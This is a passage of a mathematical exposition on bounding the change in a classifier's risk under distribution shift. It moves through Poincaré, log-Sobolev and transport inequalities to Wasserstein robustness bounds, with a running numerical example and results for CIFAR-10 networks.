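For the standard normal distribution $C = 1$, and on the line the proof takes a few steps. It uses the Hermite polynomials, scaled so that the first four are

$$h_0 = 1,\qquad h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = \frac{x^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3 = \frac{x^3-3x}{\sqrt6}.$$

Under $P$, the average of $h_j h_k$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $h_k$ is $\sqrt{k}\,h_{k-1}$.

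Any function with finite variance has an expansion $f = \sum_k c_k h_k$. Its mean is $c_0$. When we square the rest and average, all the cross terms vanish, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}_P(f) = \sum_{k\ge1} c_k^2.$$

Differentiating term by term gives $f' = \sum_k \sqrt{k}\,c_k h_{k-1}$, and the same cancellation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f'^2] = \sum_{k\ge1} k\,c_k^2.$$

Every term of the second sum is at least as large as its counterpart in the first, so the variance is at most the mean squared gradient. The difference is $\sum (k-1)c_k^2$, which is zero only if $c_k = 0$ for every $k \ge 2$, so equality holds only for linear functions $a + bx$. Ledoux (1999) notes in *Concentration of Measure and Logarithmic Sobolev Inequalities* that the inequality appears in this form in the physics literature of the 1930s.

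In the running example with $s=1$, the variance of the risk is 0.0169. The linear component contributes 0.0108, the quadratic component 0.0054, and the rest 0.0007 in total. The mean squared gradient is larger, at 0.0242, because it weights the quadratic component by two and the higher ones by three or more.

Dividing the mean squared gradient by the variance gives the average degree $k$ of the risk, with each degree weighted by its share of the variance. The average degree increases from 1.43 at $s=1$ to 7.8 at $s=0.1$, because reproducing a sudden rise takes many high-degree polynomials.

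### Constants for other distributions

A normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\sigma$ times a standard one, and the same stretching divides every gradient by $\sigma$. Its Poincaré constant is therefore $\sigma^2$. For a Gaussian in several dimensions with covariance matrix $\Gamma$, Bobkov and Ledoux (2000), in *From Brunn–Minkowski to Brascamp–Lieb and to Logarithmic Sobolev Inequalities*, give the form

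$$\mathrm{Var}_P(f) \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[\langle \Gamma\nabla f, \nabla f\rangle\big].$$

The constant $C$ is then the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$, which is the variance in the direction where the inputs vary most. The matrix form can give a much smaller limit than the single constant. Suppose the pictures vary in darkness with variance 1 and, independently, in colour with variance 0.01. If the risk depends only on colour, the matrix form multiplies the mean squared gradient by 0.01, while the single constant multiplies it by 1 and gives a limit 100 times as large.

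The inequality also holds for strongly log-concave distributions, which fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian. Such a distribution has a density $e^{-V}$, where the curvature of $V$ is at least some $c > 0$ in every direction and at every point. Its Poincaré constant is at most $1/c$. For the standard normal, $V$ is $x^2/2$ plus a constant, so $c = 1$. The constant $1/c$ follows from a finer result of Brascamp and Lieb, which replaces $\Gamma$ with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of $V$. This matrix can vary from point to point, and the gradient contributes less to the bound where $V$ is more strongly curved.

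Bobkov and Ledoux show that restricting a Gaussian to a convex set does not raise its constant. An ecologist who discards all pictures outside some range of darkness can therefore still use $C=1$. But if she keeps only the pictures with darkness below −1 or above 1, no finite constant works, because a function that equals 0 on the bright pictures and 1 on the dark ones has zero gradient at every remaining input but positive variance.

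Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, use this construction to show that the source must be connected. They expect most image distributions to be connected, reasoning that one image can change smoothly into another, but they do not measure the constant.

For independent coordinates, the constant of the whole distribution is the largest of the coordinates' constants. The reason is the inequality

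$$\mathrm{Var}_P(f) \le \sum_i \mathbb{E}_P[\mathrm{Var}_i(f)],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance when only coordinate $i$ changes. Applying the one-dimensional inequality to each term produces the sum of the squared partial derivatives, which is the squared gradient norm. So 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates still have $C=1$. Dependence changes this completely. If every pair of those coordinates had correlation ½, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would be about 5,000.

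### The bound on the risk change

Putting the Poincaré inequality into the chi-squared bound gives

$$|\Delta| \le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2\big]\;\chi^2(Q\Vert P)}.$$

The bound has separate factors for the source distribution, the classifier's risk and the shift. In the running example with $s=1$, it equals $\sqrt{0.0242\times0.284} = 0.083$, and the true change is 0.066. Using the exact variance of $r$ would give 0.069, and using the variance of the loss on single labels gives 0.143. The slope of the risk therefore gives a tighter bound here than the variance we can measure on an ordinary test set.

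To use the bound, we need the gradient of the risk, which is not quite the gradient that neural network software computes. The risk is a sum over labels of the loss times the label's probability, so by the product rule

$$\nabla r(x) = \sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y) + \sum_y \ell(f(x),y)\,\nabla_x P(y\mid x).$$

The software differentiates the loss for a fixed label, so it computes the sum with $\nabla_x\ell$ but omits the sum with $\nabla_x P(y\mid x)$. The omission does not matter where the label is certain, because its probability does not change. With the zero-one loss, $\nabla_x\ell$ is zero at almost every input, and the slope of $r$ comes from the changing label probabilities. The bound is therefore easier to apply to a smooth loss on images whose labels are certain.

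### Two sources of slack

The true change is the correlation of $r$ and $w$ times their two standard deviations. Dividing by the bound gives an exact formula for the tightness ratio:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2\,\chi^2}} \;=\; \mathrm{Corr}_P(r,w)\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(r)}{C\,\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2}}.$$

We call the square root the gradient factor. It depends on the source and the classifier, and it is at most 1 by the Poincaré inequality. For a one-dimensional standard normal source, it equals one over the square root of the average degree.

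The correlation is small when much of the shift moves probability between inputs with equal risk. Suppose each picture has a second standard normal coordinate that is independent of darkness and has no effect on the classifier, and the shift moves this coordinate's mean by 0.5 too. The true change in risk stays at 0.066, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 0.284 to $e^{0.5}-1 = 0.649$. The correlation for $s=1$ falls from 0.95 to 0.63, and each further coordinate of this kind lowers it again.

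The gradient factor is small when the risk is steep without varying much overall. As $a$ grows, an oscillating risk such as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sin(ax)$ keeps roughly the same variance while its mean squared gradient grows as $a^2$, so the factor falls as $1/a$. The factor is also small when the constant $C$ is far larger than the input's variance along the direction in which the risk changes, as in the example with colour, where the factor is at most 0.1. Abrupt classifiers also have a small gradient factor, and the running example shows how quickly it falls as the width $s$ shrinks.

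| Width $s$ | Variance of $r$ | Mean squared gradient | Correlation | Gradient factor | Bound | True change | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0167 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.0169 | 0.0242 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.0197 | 0.153 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0219 | 1.52 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.658 | 0.044 | 0.07 |
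| 0 (hard error set) | 0.0222 | infinite | 0.55 | 0 | infinite | 0.044 | 0 |

The bound is exact only if $r$ is linear and $w$ is a linear function of $r$. No shift of a normal source meets both conditions, because the density ratio $w$ would then be linear in $x$ and so negative on one side. The bound is still close to exact when $r$ changes gradually, as in the row for $s=2$.

### Why sharp classifiers break the bound

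A risk that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of about $s$ has a slope of about $1/s$ there, so its squared slope is about $1/s^2$. The share of source inputs in this stretch is proportional to $s$, so the mean squared gradient grows as $1/s$. In the example, it is close to $0.0152/s$ for small $s$, and the bound is close to $0.066/\sqrt{s}$. The variance hardly changes as $s$ shrinks, because the risk still climbs from 0 to 1.

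The Hermite expansion explains why the true change does not follow. For a mean that moves by $\delta$, the density ratio has the coefficients $\delta^k/\sqrt{k!}$, so

$$\Delta = \sum_{k\ge1} \frac{\delta^k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,c_k.$$

With $s=1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the linear component contributes 0.0519 to the risk change, the quadratic component 0.0130 and all the others together 0.0009. Components of high degree $k$ contribute little when the mean moves moderately, because their weights shrink very fast with $k$. The mean squared gradient, however, multiplies their contribution to the variance by $k$. Sharpening the classifier adds high-degree components, so it raises the bound but has little effect on the risk change.

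At $s = 0.1$, the gradient bound is 0.209, which is worse than the total variation bound of 0.197, even though the latter uses no information about the classifier. Below $s = 0.061$, the gradient bound is also worse than $\tfrac12\sqrt{\chi^2} = 0.266$, which holds for any classifier because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, and below about $s = 0.0045$ the gradient bound is vacuous.

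The inequality does not apply to a function with a jump. For the hard error set, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, and putting that zero into the inequality would wrongly imply that the risk cannot change, when the error rate almost triples. The same problem arises for any classifier on unambiguous pictures, because its error rate is always an average of a function with a jump.

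### The log-Sobolev inequality

The chi-squared divergence grows exponentially with the number of shifted coordinates. If 20 independent coordinates each move by 0.5, the chi-squared divergence is $e^{5}-1 \approx 147$. The KL divergence adds up over the coordinates, so it is only $20\times0.125 = 2.5$. A gradient bound in terms of KL requires a stronger property of the source distribution.

Define the entropy of a non-negative function $g$ under $P$ as

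$$\mathrm{Ent}_P(g) = \mathbb{E}_P[g\log g] - \mathbb{E}_P[g]\log\mathbb{E}_P[g].$$

Like the variance, it is zero for a constant function and positive otherwise. The entropy of the density ratio $w$ is the KL divergence, since $\mathbb{E}_P[w]=1$ makes the subtracted term vanish. The source satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $C_{\mathrm{LS}}$ if every smooth $f$ obeys

$$\mathrm{Ent}_P(f^2) \le 2\,C_{\mathrm{LS}}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\big].$$

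According to Ledoux, Leonard Gross proved this in 1975 for the standard normal distribution, with constant 1 in any number of dimensions. Gross started from the analogous inequality for a single fair coin. Entropy adds up over independent parts as variance does, which extends the inequality to $n$ coins. As $n$ grows, the standardised number of heads approaches a normal variable by the central limit theorem. *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) counts at least 15 other proofs.

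Choosing $f = \sqrt{w}$ gives a version that is entirely about the shift:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) \le \frac{C_{\mathrm{LS}}}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\lVert\nabla\log w\rVert^2\big].$$

In the running example, $\log w = x/2 - 1/8$ has slope ½ everywhere, so the right-hand side is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14 = 0.125$, which equals the KL divergence. Equality holds here for the exponential functions $e^{\lambda x}$, as it does for linear functions in the Poincaré inequality.

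A log-Sobolev inequality implies a Poincaré inequality with the same constant. To show this, we apply the log-Sobolev inequality to $f = 1+\varepsilon g$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $g$ has mean zero. The left-hand side, the entropy of $f^2$, is then about $2\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(g)$, and the right-hand side is $2C_{\mathrm{LS}}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$. Dividing both by $2\varepsilon^2$ gives the Poincaré inequality.

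The two constants are equal for Gaussians, follow the same rule for independent coordinates, and are both at most $1/c$ under strong log-concavity. The doctoral thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* gives a result of Holley and Stroock that multiplying the density by $e^{V}$ and renormalising raises the constant by a factor of at most $e^{4\max|V|}$. If $e^{V}$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1, the constant rises by at most about 52%.

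The matrix form with the second derivatives of $V$ does not extend from variance to entropy. Bobkov and Ledoux give a counterexample with the density $2x$ between 0 and 1 and the function $f = \log x$. The gradient of $f$, weighted by the inverse second derivative of $V$ as in the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, has size 1 at every point. An entropy version of the inequality would therefore imply, by an argument of Ira Herbst, that $\log x$ has Gaussian tails. But here $-\log x$ follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is too heavy.

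### Herbst's argument

Herbst's argument turns a limit on the gradient into a limit on the exponential average $H(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda r}]$, which appears in the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the KL bound. Herbst never published the argument, and Ledoux introduces it as Herbst's "or what we believe Herbst's argument was".

Suppose that $\lVert\nabla r\rVert \le L$ everywhere and apply the log-Sobolev inequality to $f = e^{\lambda r/2}$. By the chain rule $\nabla f = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,e^{\lambda r/2}\,\nabla r$, so the mean squared gradient of $f$ is at most $\tfrac{\lambda^2L^2}{4}H(\lambda)$. The inequality becomes

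$$\mathrm{Ent}_P(e^{\lambda r}) \le \frac{C_{\mathrm{LS}}\,\lambda^2L^2}{2}\,H(\lambda).$$

The definition of entropy gives $\mathrm{Ent}_P(e^{\lambda r}) = \lambda H'(\lambda) - H(\lambda)\log H(\lambda)$. If we divide this by $\lambda^2H(\lambda)$, we get the derivative of $\tfrac1\lambda\log H(\lambda)$. Hence

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\left(\frac{\log H(\lambda)}{\lambda}\right) \le \frac{C_{\mathrm{LS}}\,L^2}{2}.$$

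As $\lambda$ goes to 0, $\tfrac1\lambda\log H(\lambda)$ goes to the mean risk $\mathbb{E}_P[r]$. Integrating from 0 to $\lambda$ and rearranging gives

$$\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_P[r])}\big] \le \frac{C_{\mathrm{LS}}\,L^2\lambda^2}{2}.$$

For a normal variable with variance $C_{\mathrm{LS}}L^2$, this would be an equality, so the upper tail of $r$ cannot be heavier than a Gaussian one. To see this, apply Markov's inequality to $e^{\lambda r}$ and choose $\lambda = t/(C_{\mathrm{LS}}L^2)$, which gives

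$$P\big(r \ge \mathbb{E}_P[r] + t\big) \le e^{-t^2/(2C_{\mathrm{LS}}L^2)}.$$

*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) extends the Gaussian case to any Lipschitz function, even one with kinks, because a Lipschitz function has a derivative at almost every point.

The bound on the risk change comes from the exponential average itself. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives $\Delta \le \mathrm{KL}/\lambda + C_{\mathrm{LS}}L^2\lambda/2$ for every $\lambda>0$. The best choice makes the two terms equal, and the same argument for $-r$ covers a fall in risk, so

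$$|\Delta| \le L\sqrt{2\,C_{\mathrm{LS}}\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)}.$$

Going through the tail bound would make the result less tight. *Stability of the Bakry-Emery theorem on $\mathbb{R}^n$* (2018) points out that the tail bound is never exact, although the bound on the exponential average can be. For the function $x$ under the standard normal, the average of $e^{\lambda x}$ equals its bound, $e^{\lambda^2/2}$, but the probability of exceeding 2 is 0.023 and the tail bound is 0.135.

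In the running example with $s=1$, $L = 0.399$, so the bound on the risk change is $0.399\times\sqrt{0.25} = 0.199$. This is more than twice the bound of 0.083 from the mean squared gradient and three times the true change. With $s=0.1$, the bound is 1.99, which is vacuous.

Herbst's argument loses tightness when it replaces the squared gradient by its largest value. Without that step, the derivative of $\tfrac1\lambda\log H$ is at most $C_{\mathrm{LS}}/2$ times the mean squared gradient under the tilted distribution $Q_\lambda$, which gives more weight to inputs with higher risk. This mean can be large even when the mean squared gradient under $P$ is small, because the tilt may favour inputs where the risk is steep. In the example, the risk is steepest at $x=2$, well into the dark pictures that the tilt makes more common.

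### The equivalent transport inequality

The right-hand side of the bound is $L$ times a quantity that does not involve the classifier. To see what that quantity limits, we need the dual formula of Kantorovich for the Wasserstein distance,

$$W(P,Q) = \sup\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[F] - \mathbb{E}_P[F] \;:\; F \text{ has Lipschitz constant at most } 1\big\}.$$

Herbst's argument covers every such $F$, with $L=1$, so the source satisfies the transport inequality

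$$W(P,Q) \le \sqrt{2C\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)}\quad\text{for every } Q,$$

with $C = C_{\mathrm{LS}}$. A target that is close to the source in KL divergence must therefore also be close in distance travelled.

Bobkov and Götze (1999), in *Exponential integrability and transportation cost related to logarithmic Sobolev inequalities*, are the source of an exact equivalence. The transport inequality holds with constant $C$ if and only if

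$$\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(F-\mathbb{E}_P[F])}\big] \le \frac{C\lambda^2}{2}$$

for every $\lambda$ and every $F$ with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The Donsker–Varadhan step above proves that the exponential inequality implies the transport inequality. For the converse, start from the transport inequality and use the fact that $\sqrt{2C\,\mathrm{KL}}$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda + C\lambda/2$ for every positive $\lambda$. This gives

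$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[F]-\mathbb{E}_P[F]\big) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) \le \frac{C\lambda^2}{2}$$

for every $Q$. Now choose $Q$ with a density ratio proportional to $e^{\lambda F}$. For this $Q$ the left-hand side equals $\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda(F-\mathbb{E}_P[F])}]$, which is the required inequality. Replacing $F$ by $-F$ covers negative $\lambda$.

In the running example, the Wasserstein distance and $\sqrt{2\times0.125}$ are both 0.5, so the transport inequality holds with equality. The bound of 0.199 is loose only because it uses the steepest slope of the loss anywhere instead of the slopes along the paths the inputs take.

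A log-Sobolev inequality is sufficient for the transport inequality but not necessary. *Integral criteria for transportation cost inequalities* (Gozlan, 2006) characterises a large class of transport inequalities by whether an exponential of the transport cost has a finite average. For the average distance used here, the inequality holds with some constant $C$ if $e^{a\lVert x\rVert^2}$ has a finite average under $P$ for some $a>0$.

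The pictures with the middle range of darkness removed satisfy neither a Poincaré nor a log-Sobolev inequality, but they meet this condition because their tails are still Gaussian. The Lipschitz constant must then be large enough to account for the rise in risk across the gap, even though no input lies there.

Every bounded source also meets the condition. If no two inputs lie more than $D$ apart, Hoeffding's lemma gives $C = D^2/4$. With this constant, the bound is never tighter than the one from Pinsker's inequality with the actual range of $r$, because $LD$ is at least as large as that range.

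A log-Sobolev inequality also gives a stronger transport inequality, which bounds the root mean square of the distance travelled rather than its average. In *Hypercontractivity of Hamilton–Jacobi Equations*, Bobkov, Gentil and Ledoux (2001) use these equations to connect the two inequalities.

### What the stronger assumption buys

A distribution can satisfy a Poincaré inequality without satisfying a log-Sobolev inequality. The two-sided exponential distribution, with density $\tfrac12e^{-|x|}$, has a Poincaré constant of 4. If we shift it by $\delta$, the Wasserstein distance is $\delta$ and the KL divergence is $\delta + e^{-\delta} - 1$. A shift of 100 has a divergence of 99, so the transport inequality would need a constant above 50. The required constant grows without bound as the shift grows. A log-Sobolev inequality would imply the transport inequality with a finite constant, so this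 distribution cannot satisfy one.

*Entropies, convexity, and functional inequalities* explains that, for Lipschitz functions, Herbst's method gives Gaussian tails from a log-Sobolev inequality but only exponential tails from a Poincaré inequality. With exponential tails, the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ for an unbounded loss may be finite only for $\lambda$ below some limit. For large shifts, the Donsker–Varadhan bound can then grow in proportion to the KL divergence rather than to its square root.

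Both inequalities hold for Gaussian sources, and which bound is better depends on the size of the shift. With $s=1$, the bound from the mean squared gradient is smaller when the mean moves by up to about 1.75. When the mean moves by 2, that bound is 1.14, which is vacuous, while the bound from the log-Sobolev inequality is 0.80 and the true change is 0.42.

If the 20 independent coordinates each shift by 0.5, the factor that depends on the shift is 12.1 in the chi-squared bound and 2.24 in the log-Sobolev bound, where it equals the distance between the two means. The log-Sobolev bound is exact at any distance when the loss is linear in the input and its gradient points in the direction of the shift.

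Because an error probability is bounded, Pinsker's inequality already limits the change in risk to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ for any classifier and any source distribution. The log-Sobolev bound improves on this only if $L\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{LS}}} < \tfrac12$. For a standard normal input, this means that the error probability, even at its steepest slope, would take more than two standard deviations to rise from 0 to 1. The running example meets this condition only for $s$ above 0.8. The log-Sobolev bound is much more useful for losses without an upper limit, such as the logarithmic loss commonly used in training, because Pinsker's inequality gives no bound for them.

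## What changes when the shift moves each input a short distance?

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that these are independent standard normal variables under the source distribution, and that a new camera adds 0.1 to each. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions of any one number is 0.04. For the whole picture, the means are $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$ apart, which gives a total variation distance of 0.994, a Hellinger distance of 0.989 and a chi-squared divergence of $e^{30.72}-1$, or about $2\times10^{13}$. The total variation bound therefore allows the error rate to change by almost 1, and the Poincaré bound multiplies the root mean square gradient by 4.7 million.

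These distances are correct, because some classifiers would fail. The average of the 3,072 numbers has a standard deviation of 0.018, and the new camera raises it by 0.1. A classifier that errs whenever this average exceeds 0.05 has an error rate of 0.3% before the shift and 99.7% after it. Any bound that uses only densities must allow for such a classifier. To rule it out, we need a limit on how quickly the risk changes with the input and a measure of how far the inputs have moved.

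A second weakness of density comparisons is that some of them exclude every distribution containing inputs that the source never produced. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, note that a KL ball around a finite sample contains only reweightings of that sample. They make the same claim about Hellinger balls, but there it is too strong. The mixtures of original and recoloured digits that Weber and colleagues tested include new inputs, yet they lie at a Hellinger distance below 1 from the original digits. A Wasserstein ball contains distributions on entirely new inputs, provided these lie near the old ones.

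### The Lipschitz bound

Pair each source input $X$ with a target input $X'$ in any way that gives the two the right distributions. The risk change is the average of $r(X')-r(X)$, and no single difference exceeds the Lipschitz constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. So $|\Delta| \le L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X'-X\rVert$ for every pairing, and the best pairing gives

$$|\Delta| \le L\,W(P,Q).$$

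Applying Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality to $r/L$ gives the same inequality. The duality also shows that no smaller bound follows from $L$ and $W$ alone, because its supremum runs over all 1-Lipschitz functions.

In the running example $W = 0.5$, so the Lipschitz bound is 0.20 for $s=1$ and 2.0 for $s=0.1$, which is vacuous. The true changes are 0.066 and 0.044. The log-Sobolev inequality gave the same two bounds, but the Lipschitz bound requires no assumption about the source distribution.

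The bound for $s=1$ is close to the largest rise in risk that a shift of this distance could cause. In the worst shift, the 31% of source pictures with darkness between 0.48 and 2.70 all move to 2.70, and the others stay where they are. The average move over all pictures is 0.5, and the risk rises by 0.172. The Lipschitz bound is slightly higher because it uses the steepest slope for every move, while the slope is that steep only near $x=2$.

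For some unbounded losses the Lipschitz bound is exact. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves this for linear classifiers with the logistic loss, among others. The loss approaches its steepest slope far from the data, so the worst shift moves a tiny fraction of the inputs very far. If a fraction $\varepsilon/t$ moves a distance $t$, the average distance is $\varepsilon$ and the average loss rises by nearly $L\varepsilon$ when $t$ is large. An ecologist worried about slightly darker pictures would probably not consider a shift that leaves almost every picture unchanged and makes a few extremely dark.

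### The worst case for small shifts

To make long moves more expensive, replace the average distance by

$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert^p\big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum again runs over all pairings. The distance used so far is $W_1$, and $W_\infty$ is the longest move that any input has to make. In the running example every picture moves by 0.5, so $W_p = 0.5$ for all $p$.

For small $\varepsilon$, Bartl and colleagues and Gao and colleagues give the worst-case risk to first order:

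$$\sup_{W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[r] = \mathbb{E}_P[r] + \varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla r\rVert^q\big)^{1/q} + o(\varepsilon),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The remainder $o(\varepsilon)$ shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. We can derive the formula by writing the target input as $X+Z$, where the displacement $Z$ may depend on $X$ and satisfies $\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^p\le\varepsilon^p$. The risk at $X+Z$ is about $r(X)+\nabla r(X)\cdot Z$. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of $\nabla r(X)\cdot Z$ by $\varepsilon(\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla r\rVert^q)^{1/q}$, with equality when each input moves in the direction of its gradient by a distance proportional to $\lVert\nabla r\rVert^{q-1}$. For $p=2$, an input where the risk is twice as steep moves twice as far. Bartl and colleagues require $p$ to lie strictly between 1 and infinity, a continuous gradient that grows no faster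 than $\lVert x\rVert^{p-1}$, and a source with a finite $p$th moment.

For $p=2$, the first-order formula and the Poincaré bound both use the root mean square of the gradient. The Poincaré bound multiplies it by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the first-order formula multiplies it by the distance. These factors are 0.533 and 0.5 respectively in the running example, but 4.7 million and 5.54 in the example with 3,072 coordinates.

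The table compares the first-order increase at $\varepsilon=0.5$ with the exact worst case, computed numerically where no closed form exists. It includes the limiting cases $p=1$ and $p=\infty$.

| Ball | Gradient term | First order, $s=1$ | Exact worst case, $s=1$ | First order, $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | Largest slope | 0.199 | 0.172 | 1.99 |
| $W_2$ | Root mean square slope | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.196 |
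| $W_\infty$ | Average slope | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.027 |

For $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ the first-order value is too low, so it is an approximation and not a bound. In the $W_\infty$ ball the worst shift is the move to the right by 0.5, which raises the risk by 0.066, while the formula predicts 0.052. The formula underestimates the increase because most source pictures lie to the left of $x=2$, where the slope increases as they move right.

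Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, give a condition under which the first-order value is an upper bound. They prove it for differences in treatment between groups of people, but the argument works for any worst case. Let $w(\varepsilon)$ be the largest increase in risk within distance $\varepsilon$, and suppose that $w(a+b)\le w(a)+w(b)$. Dividing the distance into $n$ equal steps gives $w(\varepsilon)\le n\,w(\varepsilon/n)$, and as $n$ grows the right-hand side approaches the first-order value, $\varepsilon$ times the slope of $w$ at zero. A $W_1$ ball always meets the condition, because a mixture of two shifted distributions is at most as far from the source as the average of their distances. For $W_2$, the same argument works with squared distances, which is not enough to prove the condition.

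If the condition fails, we can bound the remainder directly. Suppose the gradient of $r$ itself has Lipschitz constant $M$, so that the risk curves by at most $M$ in any direction. Then $r(X+Z)\le r(X)+\nabla r(X)\cdot Z+\tfrac M2\lVert Z\rVert^2$, and for $p=2$

$$|\Delta| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2}+\frac{M\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

In the running example, $M = 0.242/s^2$. For $s=1$, the term containing $M$ adds 0.030 to the first-order value and gives a valid bound of 0.108. For $s=0.1$, it adds 3.0, because a move of 0.5 is five times the width over which the risk rises, and the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the risk where the input ends up. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) covers further terms of the expansion.

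### A certificate from the dual problem

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the expansion altogether. They choose a price $\gamma$ for moving an input and compute the highest loss it could reach after paying for the move:

$$\phi_\gamma(x) = \sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\lVert z-x\rVert^2\big\}.$$

For every pairing, $\ell(X')$ is at most $\phi_\gamma(X)+\gamma\lVert X'-X\rVert^2$. Averaging both sides gives a limit on the target risk for every $Q$ with $W_2(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$:

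$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \gamma\varepsilon^2+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(X)].$$

Any value of $\gamma$ gives a valid limit, and by the duality theorem the best value gives the exact worst case. This replaces the search over distributions with a small search for each input and a search over the single number $\gamma$. If the average of $\phi_\gamma$ comes from a finite test set, we must also add a margin for sampling error.

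The search for $z$ is the hard part, because stopping short of the maximum gives too small a value of $\phi_\gamma$ and an invalid certificate. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the maximum is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which compute the larger of their input and zero and so are not smooth. For a smooth loss and a large enough $\gamma$, the expression in braces is concave in $z$, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. When the penalty is $\gamma$ times the squared distance, concavity requires $\gamma$ to be above $M/2$.

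In the running example with $s=1$, treating $r$ as the loss, the best $\gamma$ is about 0.21. This exceeds $M/2$, which is 0.12, so the certificate is both computable and exact, and it allows an increase of 0.094. With $s=0.1$, $\gamma$ must be at least 12.1, so the term $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ alone is 3.0. That term would be only 0.03 if the distance were 0.05 instead of 0.5. The authors accordingly promise guarantees for "small to moderate" amounts of robustness. This limitation may also explain why the certificate became vacuous so quickly in the comparison by Weber and colleagues.

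The same construction can be used for training. At each step, the algorithm moves a training input to its maximiser $z$ and updates the weights on the moved input. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The penalty on distance stays fixed, so one computation gives a limit for every distance. The limit is exact at the distance the inputs move to reach their maximisers.

### First-order estimates for image classifiers

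Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, applied the first-order formula to networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. The networks came from RobustBench, a repository of models trained to resist small changes to their inputs. The usual test lets every image change by up to a fixed amount, which corresponds to a $W_\infty$ ball. They also considered the $W_2$ ball, in which some images may change more if others change less.

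The $W_2$ attack distributes the changes according to the formula for the worst displacement. It follows the gradient in up to 50 small steps and rescales the changes whenever the total exceeds the allowance. With a limit of 8/255 on the change in any colour value, the leading networks had an average accuracy of 57.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on individual images. Their average accuracy was 45.5% under the $W_2$ attack with the same limit on the root mean square change. With changes measured by Euclidean distance and a limit of ½, the averages were 75.8% under AutoAttack and 61.7% under the $W_2$ attack.

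The $W_2$ attack found these worse shifts only with a loss function that ignores misclassified images, so that the whole allowance goes to images that are still classified correctly. In the first setting, the accuracy was 61.3% with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and 79.0% with another common loss. Both are higher than under AutoAttack, although the $W_2$ ball contains every shift in the smaller $W_\infty$ ball. The measured accuracies are therefore only upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy.

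To get a lower limit on accuracy, the team converts the increase in loss into a fall in accuracy. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified images and $D$ the average on misclassified ones. When an image becomes misclassified, its loss rises from about $C$ to about $D$, so if the average loss rises by $h$, accuracy should fall by at most $h/(D-C)$. If $C$ is 0.2, $D$ is 2.2 and $h$ is 0.1, the most accuracy should fall is 5 percentage points. The first-order formula gives $h$ from one gradient per image. Computing the limits on accuracy for a batch of 100 images took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack.

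The argument requires the two average losses $C$ and $D$ to stay the same to first order. The printed condition for this is very strong because it requires that no shift in the ball move the correctly classified images, as a group, by more than a vanishing fraction of the allowed distance. A shift that moves them all by the full distance would violate the condition, even if they were all still classified correctly.

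In the experiments, the limits were reliable for small changes across all 60 networks in one setting and all 20 in the other. For changes of size 8/255, however, the lower limit exceeded the measured accuracy of some networks. Bai and colleagues warn that their results are asymptotic and that users may apply them to shifts that are too large.

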